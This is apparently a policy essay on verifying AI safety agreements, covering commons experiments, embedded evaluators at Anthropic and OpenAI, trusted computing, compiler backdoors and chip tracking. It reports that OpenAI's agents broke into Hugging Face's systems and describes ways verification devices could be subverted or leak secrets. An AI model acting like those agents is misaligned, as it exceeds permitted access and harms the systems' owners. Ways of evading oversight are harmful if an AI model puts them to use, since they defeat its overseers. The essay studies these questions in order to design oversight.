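| No talking, no fines | 25 | −3% | No promises |
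| Discussion before every round | 10 | Close to 100% | 5% |
| Discussion before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fines without discussion | 25 | 39%, all of it lost to fees and fines | No promises |
| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | Not given |
| Groups that agreed on a plan and their own fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Groups that had the same chance but did not agree | 25 | 56% | 42% |

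Talking helped a great deal, although the theory predicted it would make no difference because nobody could enforce the participants' promises. When the total was higher than the group had agreed, people scolded the unknown offender ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), who often went back to the promised amount. Fines without discussion achieved much less, and a few people used them to take revenge on those they suspected of fining them. A later experiment, reported in *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), also found that communication did more than penalties.

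The last two rows are weaker evidence. Only six groups had the chance to write their own rules, and the four that did may have been more cooperative to begin with. But field studies support the same conclusion. Ostrom cites a comparison of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, where crude systems that farmers built from mud, rock and sticks produced higher yields than modern concrete ones run by government agencies. She also describes governments that took over forests from local users, lacked the staff to guard them, and so left them open to everybody.

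### What the experiments supplied for free

The small group is the easiest of Ostrom's conditions for AI to meet. Miailhe's twelve leading companies are not many more than the eight participants, and an agreement between the United States and China would have two parties. But the eight participants had equal numbers of tokens and equal prospects, whereas the United States has several times China's computing power. Ostrom's handbook chapter, *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, described the effects of group size and of differences between members as the two big puzzles that theory had not solved. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) listed large resources that depend on international cooperation among the hardest to manage.

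AI companies and governments also deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that cheats this year could suffer for it next year. This deterrent fails if a company thinks it is about to gain a permanent lead, because it would then have little reason to care what its rivals thought of it afterwards.

The biggest difference is that the participants learned the group's true total after every round, even when they could not see who had invested what. The experimenters' computer supplied it, and nobody had to pay for it or reveal a secret to get it. With only two parties, each could use a true total to work out exactly what the other had done. A and B have no such source of information, and most of the technology in the proposals for AI is an attempt to create one.

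The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can manage without an outside enforcer, but much weaker evidence that they can manage without verification. Ostrom lists monitoring among the main problems a group has to solve, and says that no amount of it removes the temptation to cheat. The farmers she studied could monitor each other easily because anyone walking past could see who was taking water out of turn.

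A commons also tolerates some cheating. If each of eight participants independently breaks a promise 5 per cent of the time, at least one does so in 34 per cent of rounds. A larger stock of tokens increased the temptation to cheat, and the rate of broken promises rose to 13 per cent, which raises the share of rounds with at least one broken promise to 67 per cent. Participants still earned good returns from the pool because one person's extra tokens did limited damage. A training limit that a single secret breach can defeat would fail at these rates.

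Norms seem able to replace technical verification where conduct is already visible and a breach does only modest harm. Some promises about AI meet both conditions, such as a promise to publish a safety report before each release, but a secret limit on training does not.

### When a check signals distrust

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, found that checking up on people can make them behave worse. In their experiment, one player, the agent, received 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the principal. The experimenters doubled the gift. The principal could either leave the choice open or require a minimum gift of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. Agents stated in advance what they would give in each case.

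| Minimum the principal could require | Average gift with a free choice | Average gift under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Principals who required a minimum of 5 points could expect about half of what they would have received by requiring nothing. Purely selfish agents would give nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so a principal facing such agents should always set one. But most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those who did said they saw it as a sign of distrust. In another version, the experimenters imposed a minimum of 10 points themselves, and agents gave more than when the principal had chosen it.

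Later work makes the effect look smaller. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) ran four replications of the versions with the two lower minimums, using 476 participants. They mostly found hidden costs again, but these were usually too small to outweigh the benefit of the control.

Control can do this kind of damage only where there is goodwill to lose. An agent who would have given nothing gives at least 5 when the minimum is 5. The governments of the United States and China do not restrain their AI programmes as a favour to each other, so a treaty with inspections would put little goodwill at risk. Because a treaty would apply the same checks to both sides, it would also be less accusatory than a principal's decision to control one agent.

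Controls could damage more goodwill inside a company than in the experiment. Engineers who report a problem with their own model usually do so because they want the work to be safe, and treating them as suspects could well lead them to report only what the rules require. The results also suggest that weak controls are the worst kind, because they offend people without securing much, and most of the checks now available for AI are weak. Still, the players were anonymous and the stakes were small, so the experiment is a reason for companies to introduce checks carefully rather than do without them.

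The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum raised a deeper objection in *Securing Trust Online* (2001), when companies were promising that passwords, encryption and surveillance would make people trust the internet. She argued that trusting someone means accepting vulnerability to them, so security that removes the vulnerability makes people safe but makes trust unnecessary. Such security also guards mostly against outsiders, while the worst betrayals may come from insiders, such as the respectable company that runs the system. She accepted that people sometimes need safety more than trust, but warned that a fully secured world would allow much less freedom and variety.

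For A and B, the objection applies more to blocking than to auditing. If A's chips cannot exceed the limit, B learns nothing about A's intentions from a year of compliance. If A's engineers then found a way around the block, B would have no record of A's restraint to rely on. If the chips only keep records, A could have broken the limit and chose not to, so each clean inspection gives B some reason to trust A.

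### The people behind the code

Blockchains are the best place to look for a system that replaced norms with proof, because many of their early supporters promised one. Primavera De Filippi, Morshed Mannan and Wessel Reijers (2020) dispute that promise in *Blockchain as a Confidence Machine*. They distinguish trust from confidence. People who trust knowingly take a risk on someone else's conduct, as when they lend money to a friend. People who have confidence expect a system to behave predictably and hardly think about the risk, as when they step into a lift.

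On this view, a blockchain gives users confidence that the software will apply its rules, because the code is public, the mathematics is sound and miners earn money by following the rules. That confidence depends on trust in the people who write the code, run the machines and decide when to change the rules, and on some way of governing what they do. Users tend to notice this dependence only when something goes wrong.

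The DAO, an investment fund that existed as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, went wrong in 2016. Investors had put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, and were to vote on how to spend it. Under the fund's terms, the code took precedence over any description of it in ordinary language.

The program mistakenly sent ether to a withdrawing investor before reducing the investor's balance. In June, an attacker withdrew money through another program, which responded to each payment by immediately requesting the same money again. The fund had not yet reduced the balance, so it paid each time. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

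Every computer on the network had correctly verified these transactions as valid, but most users thought the result was theft. A rule in the fund's code prevented the attacker from spending the ether for about four weeks, while the community argued over what to do. Some said that a ledger people could rewrite after a bad outcome was no better than a bank. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87 per cent supported taking the ether back, though holders of only about 5 per cent of all ether took part.

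In July, the developers released new software that moved the ether to a contract that let the investors recover it. Nobody could force the miners, exchanges and users to install it. Most did, and their version kept the name Ethereum. A minority continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money. Cryptography could not establish which ledger was the real one, because both followed their own rules.

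Buterin, who had supported the change, later argued in *The Most Important Scarce Resource Is Legitimacy* (2021) that legitimacy decides such things. He calls an outcome legitimate when people accept it and do their part in bringing it about because each expects the others to do the same. He thinks this expectation can arise because the outcome seems fair, comes from an accepted process, continues what existed before, or follows from the decisions of someone who has performed well. It can also arise because those affected took part in choosing the outcome, or because somebody strong enough imposed it.

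His main example is Steem, a blockchain for social media. In 2020, the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind it, along with a large stock of its coins. He gained control of the network under its own rules, helped by exchanges that voted with their customers' coins. Much of the community then left together for a copy called Hive, which carried over everyone's balances except those of people who had taken part in the takeover. Sun's voting power could not make people treat his version as the one that mattered.

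Both cases show norms supporting verification. The public ledger gave everyone the same accurate account of what had happened, which made it much easier to act together, but the users still had to decide how to respond. If A and B had perfect records of each other's training runs, they would likewise have to agree beforehand on what counts as a breach and what the consequences will be.

Users of a chip that enforces rules cannot break away as Hive's users did. Ethereum's users could install new software on their own machines, but the owner of a FlexHEG chip cannot change its rules without enough of the authorised signatures. This protects a treaty from a government that wants to leave, but it also prevents ordinary users from escaping a bad decision. The signers would therefore need more legitimacy than the people who run a blockchain. States that didn't accept them would probably stop buying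 the chips.

### A pledge that Anthropic dropped in public

AI companies have made many promises that no technology verifies. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to pausing model development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped this commitment in a new version of the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

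Anthropic published the new policy, so nobody needed a chip or an inspector to discover the change. In terms of the deterrence condition, detection was certain, but the company kept whatever it gained by continuing. The only penalty was to its reputation. That was too weak an incentive to preserve the pledge, and better detection would have made no direct difference.

Supporters of verification can reasonably reply that it might have preserved Anthropic's pledge. Anthropic had promised to pause alone and gave competition as its reason for changing its mind. If its rivals had made the same promise, and each company could have confirmed that the others were keeping it, pausing would have put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage. But the rivals would first have had to make the promise, and verification could not have made them do so.

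Reputation also works poorly when the public cannot easily tell what companies do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compared reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It found a large enough gap to call stated commitments "an unreliable proxy" for actual safety practice. It also found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

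### Evaluators with desks in the building

Amodei's September 2026 proposal relies on people to close that gap. Evaluators embedded in a company would check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models, according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

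The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared reports would leak trade secrets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any limits on its access.

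On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

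Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of the company's risk reports and needs approval to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate level whose evaluators would see more than SecureBio and could publish without approval.

OpenAI's programme began a month later and is more limited. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire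 will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what evaluators have missed.

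OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. In its announcement, as ITPro quotes it, OpenAI promises access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation requires.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, which is considerably more access than outsiders used to get. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property, but Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right matters because readers who know what Apollo could not see will not assume that OpenAI has no problems just because the report found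 none.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but says the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge, which he reads as a retreat from the stronger promise. This seems right on the published terms, though the company could still expand the pilot.

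### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks that if METR had to be as independent as a financial auditor, it would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

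Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR's right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism, but the point about authority remains. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited and chose their evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement. Amodei's comparison with banking is therefore overstated until a law gives the evaluators a right to be there.

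The number of evaluators may be an even harder limit. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated, spending a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but these points come from the investigators themselves.

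Six people can interview a few dozen employees and read a few thousand pages, a tiny part of what a frontier company produces in four months. An evaluator who relies on an AI system to read a company's records has to trust that system and whoever made it, which brings back some of the problems that made people want technical proof.

Simple technology could help evaluators even while more advanced methods remain unfinished. If OpenAI gave Apollo the hashes of its internal logs each day, Apollo could later check a random sample for alterations. The evaluators would still need their own judgement to understand the logs, and interviews to learn what was never logged. Using both the hashes and the interviews would work better than using either alone, because a cheater would have to falsify the records as they were made and also keep the staff quiet.

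Courts, unlike evaluators, can order a company to produce documents and can penalise it, and the company cannot choose the judge. Accurate records would be useful in court too. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and OpenAI has yet to answer them in court.

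### Who decides under Plan A

Plan A has much more verification than anything the companies have agreed to. Its critics mostly accept that the monitoring might work and ask what the two governments would do with the results. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, describes it as half a deal. The plan explains in detail how governments would see all large-scale computing, and how each could destroy the other's computing but would lose its own as a result, but it has almost nothing on how they would decide which uses to allow.

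In an example the review takes from the plan, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with models that keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it, because tests before release would no longer show how a model will behave later. The two presidents argue and threaten each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. More generally, countries in the plan would ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

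The review objects that agreements normally exist to limit this sort of bargaining. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has a dispute procedure meant to produce different results than raw power would. Without something similar, the two governments would have few options between verbal protest and destroying a large part of both economies. The review also doubts that anyone can find a suitable procedure. If only two countries vote, nobody can break a tie, and neither is likely to give a third country the deciding vote.

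One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had chosen correctly. The author invited critics to propose something better, and argued that openness about research combined with mutual vulnerability would significantly improve on the present, even if governments had to settle disputes case by case.

The critic answered that the lack of structure could stop governments from signing. They would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for a definite one, since their main rival could then cripple their economy. The rival might do so for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example because it depended less on AI chips and expected to gain an advantage. Nuclear deterrence is more stable partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to a panel of experts, who would probably disagree.

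The author is right that no better procedure exists at present. But the critic's point about signing is strong, because a plan that depends on consent can't do any good unless it is attractive enough to sign. Even a modest rule would help, such as suspending a disputed technique for six months while a joint panel studies it. This rule would favour whichever side wanted delay, so the two governments would have to argue about it too, but they could do so before a crisis, when less depended on the answer.

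Another objection is that no device can check whether leaders interpret the results honestly. If monitoring showed that a site used more power than its declared work required, an official would have to decide whether this was an accounting error or a secret project. Even when monitoring works, the people in charge may explain away what it finds. The plan's own appendix on possible failures includes regulators who defer to the companies they oversee, and decision-makers who underestimate a risk because they want their own programme to succeed.

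The plan's defence is that mutual vulnerability makes cheating unprofitable whatever a leader's character. This covers deliberate cheating better than self-deception. A president who sincerely believes a risky project is safe does not think he is breaking the agreement, so the threat of retaliation may not restrain him. The plan's author came closest to a further reply when discussing privacy, arguing that companies and governments would find it harder to abuse their power if the public knew much more about how companies train AI and how governments regulate it. Outside scientists could then see the same evidence as the president and say publicly that he had misread it. Whether he listened would depend on the consequences of ignoring them, which differ a good deal between the United States and China.

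## Whether a verification system concentrates power itself

Somebody has to run a verification system, and running it gives them power over everyone it checks. The maker of a chip that signs reports about the software it runs may be able to forge those reports. Whoever writes the list of approved programs decides what the chip's owner can run without raising suspicion, and whoever reads the reports learns things about the owner that others don't know. If Companies A and B handed all three jobs to one organisation, they would no longer have to trust each other, but they would have to trust that organisation not to abuse its power over them.

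Computer scientists argued about this more than twenty years ago, when the machines in question were home computers.

### The dispute over trusted computing

In the early 2000s, an alliance that included Microsoft, Intel and IBM promoted trusted computing, a design for more secure PCs. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in the August 2003 version of *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* that the design would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software it was running.

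A chip in the PC would measure the software at start-up, much as an attesting AI chip does, and release the keys to protected files only if the machine was in an approved state. The chip would also certify that state to others, so a film company could refuse to send a film to anyone whose player it had not approved.

Owners could switch the system off, but Anderson thought doing so would become too expensive. In his example, a law firm that had received protected documents from a thousand clients would need a signed certificate from each of them to move to a rival word processor. He also expected its uses to expand. First the police would get an order to delete an illegal picture from every machine, then someone would win a libel case and have a document deleted, and eventually a dictator's secret police would erase everything a dissident had written.

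He applied the argument to states too. He suggested that by 2010 an American president might have two red buttons, one that sent missiles to China and one that turned off all the PCs there, and that the Chinese might fear the second more. He admitted this was a slight exaggeration.

One reply, *tcpa rebuttal*, compared trusted computing to encryption, which protects good and bad programs alike, and accused Anderson of confusing the chip with Microsoft's plans and with copy protection. This is a reasonable defence of the chip, but it does not address Anderson's main worry about what powerful companies would demand once they could get reliable reports from other people's machines.

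*Trusted Computing* (Schoen 2003), an essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, accepted most of the design but objected mainly to attestation, in which a computer reports what software it is running. Some banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's web browser, and Microsoft's own network, MSN, briefly blocked rival browsers. Users could get around both restrictions by setting another browser to identify itself as Microsoft's. This would no longer work if a website could demand an attestation.

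Schoen proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner who was physically at the machine make it sign a report describing whatever software the owner chose. A virus could not do this, so a bank could still detect that a virus had altered a customer's computer. An employer could still check its staff's PCs, because the employer owns them. Attestation would therefore reveal only changes made without the owner's knowledge. Schoen writes in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies resisted the idea.

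### Why a treaty cannot have an override

The override suits a consumer dealing with a bank, because both want the consumer's computer to be free of viruses. Between A and B it would make the reports worthless, because A could train a model with ten times the permitted computation and use the override in its own data centre to make every chip report that it had stayed under the limit.

Schoen conceded that the override would disappoint developers who wanted to trust remote computers but not their owners, and that it could not stop people from cheating in online games. B is in the same position as those developers. Anderson gives an everyday example, which he credits to Roger Needham, the head of Microsoft's research in Europe: used-car buyers benefit if the seller cannot turn back the odometer.

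So a treaty has to treat the chips' owner as a possible cheat, just as Schoen complained that trusted computing treated the computer's owner. This is easier to justify for a company with thousands of chips that has agreed to a limit and negotiated how others will check it than for a bank's customer, who has no such bargaining power.

Stanford CIS (2003), a centre for internet law, discussed leaving the reports accurate and regulating their misuse instead. The writer was unsure which remedy was better, but suspected that lawyers would prefer regulation and technologists the override. For AI, only regulation preserves the check. An agreement could allow B to use A's reports only to check the training limit. Two companies in one country could ask a court to enforce that clause, but two rival states would have trouble enforcing it.

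### A corrupted tool that leaves no trace

Even if everyone agreed on who should read the reports, they would still have to trust the tools that built the reporting device. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained the difficulty with a compiler, a program that turns the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. Thompson, who had helped to create the Unix operating system, corrupted the compiler in three steps:

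1. He changed its source code so that whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this.
2. He added a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it put both changes into the new version.
3. He compiled this source once, installed the result and deleted both changes from the source.

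The source code was now clean, but any compiler built from it with the corrupted compiler was corrupted too. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. He added that such tricks are harder to detect in lower-level programs, and almost impossible to detect in a processor's built-in instructions.

B's engineers could therefore read every line of a published chip design, find nothing wrong, and still receive a chip that worked against them, because the software that turned the design into a physical layout had added circuitry. Baker and colleagues see the same danger in the first code a chip runs, which nothing else can measure.

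Thompson's conclusion is slightly too pessimistic. An annotated edition of his lecture points to a countermeasure from David A. Wheeler's later PhD dissertation. A tester compiles the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the original compiler is uncorrupted, the final output should match it exactly, provided that compiling the same source always gives the same result. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. People still have to trust something, but with this test they don't have to trust any one supplier.

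### What the case against back doors covers

In *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), fifteen security experts opposed laws that would guarantee the police access to encrypted messages. Governments had sought such access in the 1990s, when the United States proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device containing a government master key. They gave up the wider effort in 2000, under pressure from industry and some American allies.

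Abelson and colleagues give three technical reasons against such access. It would reverse the good practice of deleting keys immediately after use, which prevents a thief from reading old messages. It would make systems more complex and therefore easier to break. And it would create stores of keys that attract attackers. Security engineers normally protect very valuable keys by keeping them offline or splitting them among several holders, but both are impractical when the police want access quickly. Chinese agents showed the danger when they broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn whom the Americans were watching.

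These objections, together with those from the trusted-computing dispute, apply differently to a device that only reports and one that can also stop a chip:

| Objection | Device that only reports | Device that can also stop the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders gain control of the machine | Only if the owner depends on people who demand good reports | Yes, directly |
| A foreign government could switch off a country's computers | No | Yes |
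| Corrupted tools may have built it | It could lie or leak secrets | It could also contain a hidden off-switch |
| Someone may steal the keys | The thief could forge reports | The thief could also stop machines |
| Old records become a target | Yes, if the owner has to keep them for later checks | Not because of the off-switch |
| Governments will disagree about who gets access | Yes, over who reads the reports | Yes, over who can order a stop |

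The argument about speed mostly doesn't apply to AI. Nobody needs a treaty's signing keys urgently, so the parties can keep them offline and require several holders to approve each use. The exception is an emergency stop. To halt a runaway AI within an hour, the signers would have to keep their keys within reach, where thieves could find them more easily.

The problem of secrecy applies even less to verification. Abelson and colleagues point out that the police would normally use their access covertly, which makes that access hard to test. A and B would both know about the devices in their data centres and could test spare ones by attacking them for as long as they liked.

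A system that only reports on chips can still lead to their being stopped, though. A chip's maker could withhold repairs and software updates from owners whose reports look suspicious, which could make their chips unusable. And if the reporting device sits in the path of the chip's data and accepts new software, an update could turn it into an off-switch. A state that fears others could shut off its chips therefore has good reason to prefer devices with no physical means of interfering with the chip, such as a power meter or a passive tap on a cable, even if they report less.

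### Tracking Nvidia's chips

The United States has been moving towards one kind of reporting device. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. According to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026), the bill would require chipmakers to track where their AI processors are and tell the government if they suspect a forbidden user has them.

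A chip can show where it is by answering a signal quickly. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore sends a random number and gets the chip's signed answer within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow answer proves little, since the network might be busy. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer with the stolen key and ship the chip elsewhere.

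China reacted within months, at the end of July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator referred to the calls in Congress for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In a company post the following week, its chief security officer, David Reber, also rejected kill switches, arguing that hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. He cited the Clipper Chip as a warning.

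The American chip industry also opposed the tracking bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him during technical discussions that of course they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

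The private answer is consistent with the public one about kill switches, because a chip can reveal its location without containing an off-switch. But a Chinese buyer who cannot inspect the chip must rely on Nvidia's statements about what else it contains.

The draft that Newsroom America describes allowed tracking through inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, or signals from the chip itself. Only the chip signals would need the technology that worried Beijing. By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to keep the Act in the final text, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs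 on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the tracking requirement was likely to become law.

This kind of verification does nothing to share control. American companies would make the chips and collect the reports, and the American government would hear about anything suspicious. Foreign owners would get no comparable information in return, such as reports on American data centres. Nvidia would also learn more about where its customers keep their machines, which could be commercially useful. A treaty that began with the same hardware would have to overcome the suspicion that it was a disguised form of export control.

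### Opening up the design

People usually respond to these worries by proposing to publish the device's design, so that nobody has to trust its maker. This helps, especially if the device is simple. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and researchers still found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years, after programmers had studied it for decades. Baker and colleagues point to open-source hypervisors, programs that keep different users' software apart on one machine, with only tens of thousands of lines. One security expert they interviewed thought such a program would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

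Publishing part of the design information for leading AI chips would also reveal less than chip companies might claim. Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of it.

But publishing a design doesn't guarantee that the chip uses it. A manufacturer could include the published security circuit for inspectors to find, while a different circuit performs its function. Publishing the design also doesn't determine who writes the list of approved programs. Anderson made this point about free software on trusted PCs. Anyone could read and change the code, but a changed version would not work with protected files until somebody paid to have it certified. Similarly, A's engineers might find and fix a flaw in an open device, then wait months for B to approve the repair.

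The chip's manufacturer usually approves its system software. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could cancel the manufacturer's key and give this authority to a verifier they choose. That would remove Nvidia's power over A but give it to the verifier, unless several parties had to approve each change.

### Several makers, or rivals building together

Using guarantee processors from three manufacturers, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, protects against a back door that only one of them has planted. If all three use the same design software, however, Thompson's trick could compromise all three chips at once. A government with authority over all three companies could also order them to plant compatible back doors.

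Rivals could instead build the device together. To check a chip's report, for example, B needs a reference measurement of the approved software, but A may not want B to see that software. Baker and colleagues suggest that A and B could create the measurement jointly, by simulating a correct start-up on a system that keeps A's code secret from B and everyone else. They would first have to build a system that they both trusted to run the simulation.

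Joint construction gives assurance only to the countries that take part. If American and Chinese engineers both approve a device, this is good evidence that neither country can use it against the other, but it isn't evidence that Brazil is safe from either. The two governments could agree on a back door that worked only on other countries' machines, and each would have a reason to keep it secret. Countries outside the project would need to examine the devices themselves.

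### Taking chips apart at random

Someone who suspects that a finished chip differs from its published design can remove its layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope, and reconstruct the circuit. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample. They have to choose the sample themselves after the factory has finished the chips, or the manufacturer could give them only chips that match the design.

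The number of chips inspectors need to examine depends on how common the altered ones are. If every chip contains the same back door, a good examination of one is enough. If only one in 1,000 is altered, inspectors need a sample of 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of including an altered chip. Destroying that many would cost $90 million at an illustrative price of $30,000 each.

Rare alterations are less useful for hiding computation than for spying. A company that hid computation on one in 1,000 of its 100,000 chips would gain the use of only 100 chips, far too few for a secret frontier model. But a single altered chip might be enough for a spy if it handled the right data. Random dismantling is therefore better at protecting B from A's cheating than at protecting A from B's spying.

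Examining a chip can also be slow, because modern chips have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding this up by having each team examine a different layer, cutting down to it in a separate copy of the chip. Inspectors could also examine only the security circuit, but they would then have to check that it was not a decoy.

### How much the reports reveal

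A verifier has less power if it learns less. Baker and colleagues describe tests that run on A's model in a protected environment and return only "pass" or "fail". One answer reveals very little, but the verifier could ask many questions. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one possibility among about a million. The agreement therefore has to limit the number and type of tests as well as the length of each answer. A could ask to see the tests first, but that would make cheating easier.

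Reports can also carry hidden messages. Schoen warned that a badly made security chip could undetectably leak secrets through its attestation certificates. Many digital signatures include a number that is supposed to be random. A dishonest chip could choose numbers that look random to an inspector but encode a secret key, a few digits at a time.

B can monitor A's chips without being able to shut them down. If A's chips need regular permission to run, Baker and colleagues suggest letting a few of A's own chips grant it while B monitors everything that enters or leaves those few. B would see every permission but could not refuse one. Someone could still halt the rest of A's chips by sabotaging the few that grant permission, so A would keep spares in secure places. This seems the best answer to the fear that B could shut down A's chips, but it leaves B able only to report a breach.

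The other common reply is that verification would check machines, not people. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale computing, which excludes the home computers in Anderson's examples. That limit may be difficult to keep. They expect breaches to become easier as chips and algorithms improve, and doubt that anyone can prevent a given capability from spreading forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced AI while others prepared defences. A government that refused to accept the eventual spread of capabilities would be tempted to monitor smaller and smaller machines, eventually including home computers.

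Some checks also intrude on people. Interviews with employees might one day use better lie detectors, a technology that Baker and colleagues warn governments could abuse. Technical methods have an advantage for civil liberties here, because inspectors who can learn more from meters need to question engineers less.

### Who can do the checking

Most of these safeguards need rare skills and expensive equipment. Large chip companies and major states can take apart an advanced chip and reconstruct its circuits. Most countries would have to hire one of them or pool their money to set up a shared laboratory. Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, the specific problems in their proposals were getting little or no research. They mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG-style devices in 2024, which is a small sum relative to the price of electron microscopes.

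Attackers sometimes need much less. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high official certification. An expert told Baker and colleagues that the security community had managed to break every device of this kind it had got hold of. This suggests the devices are not very secure, but it is also a good argument for letting outsiders buy them and try to break them, since official certifiers had approved a component that one student could break.

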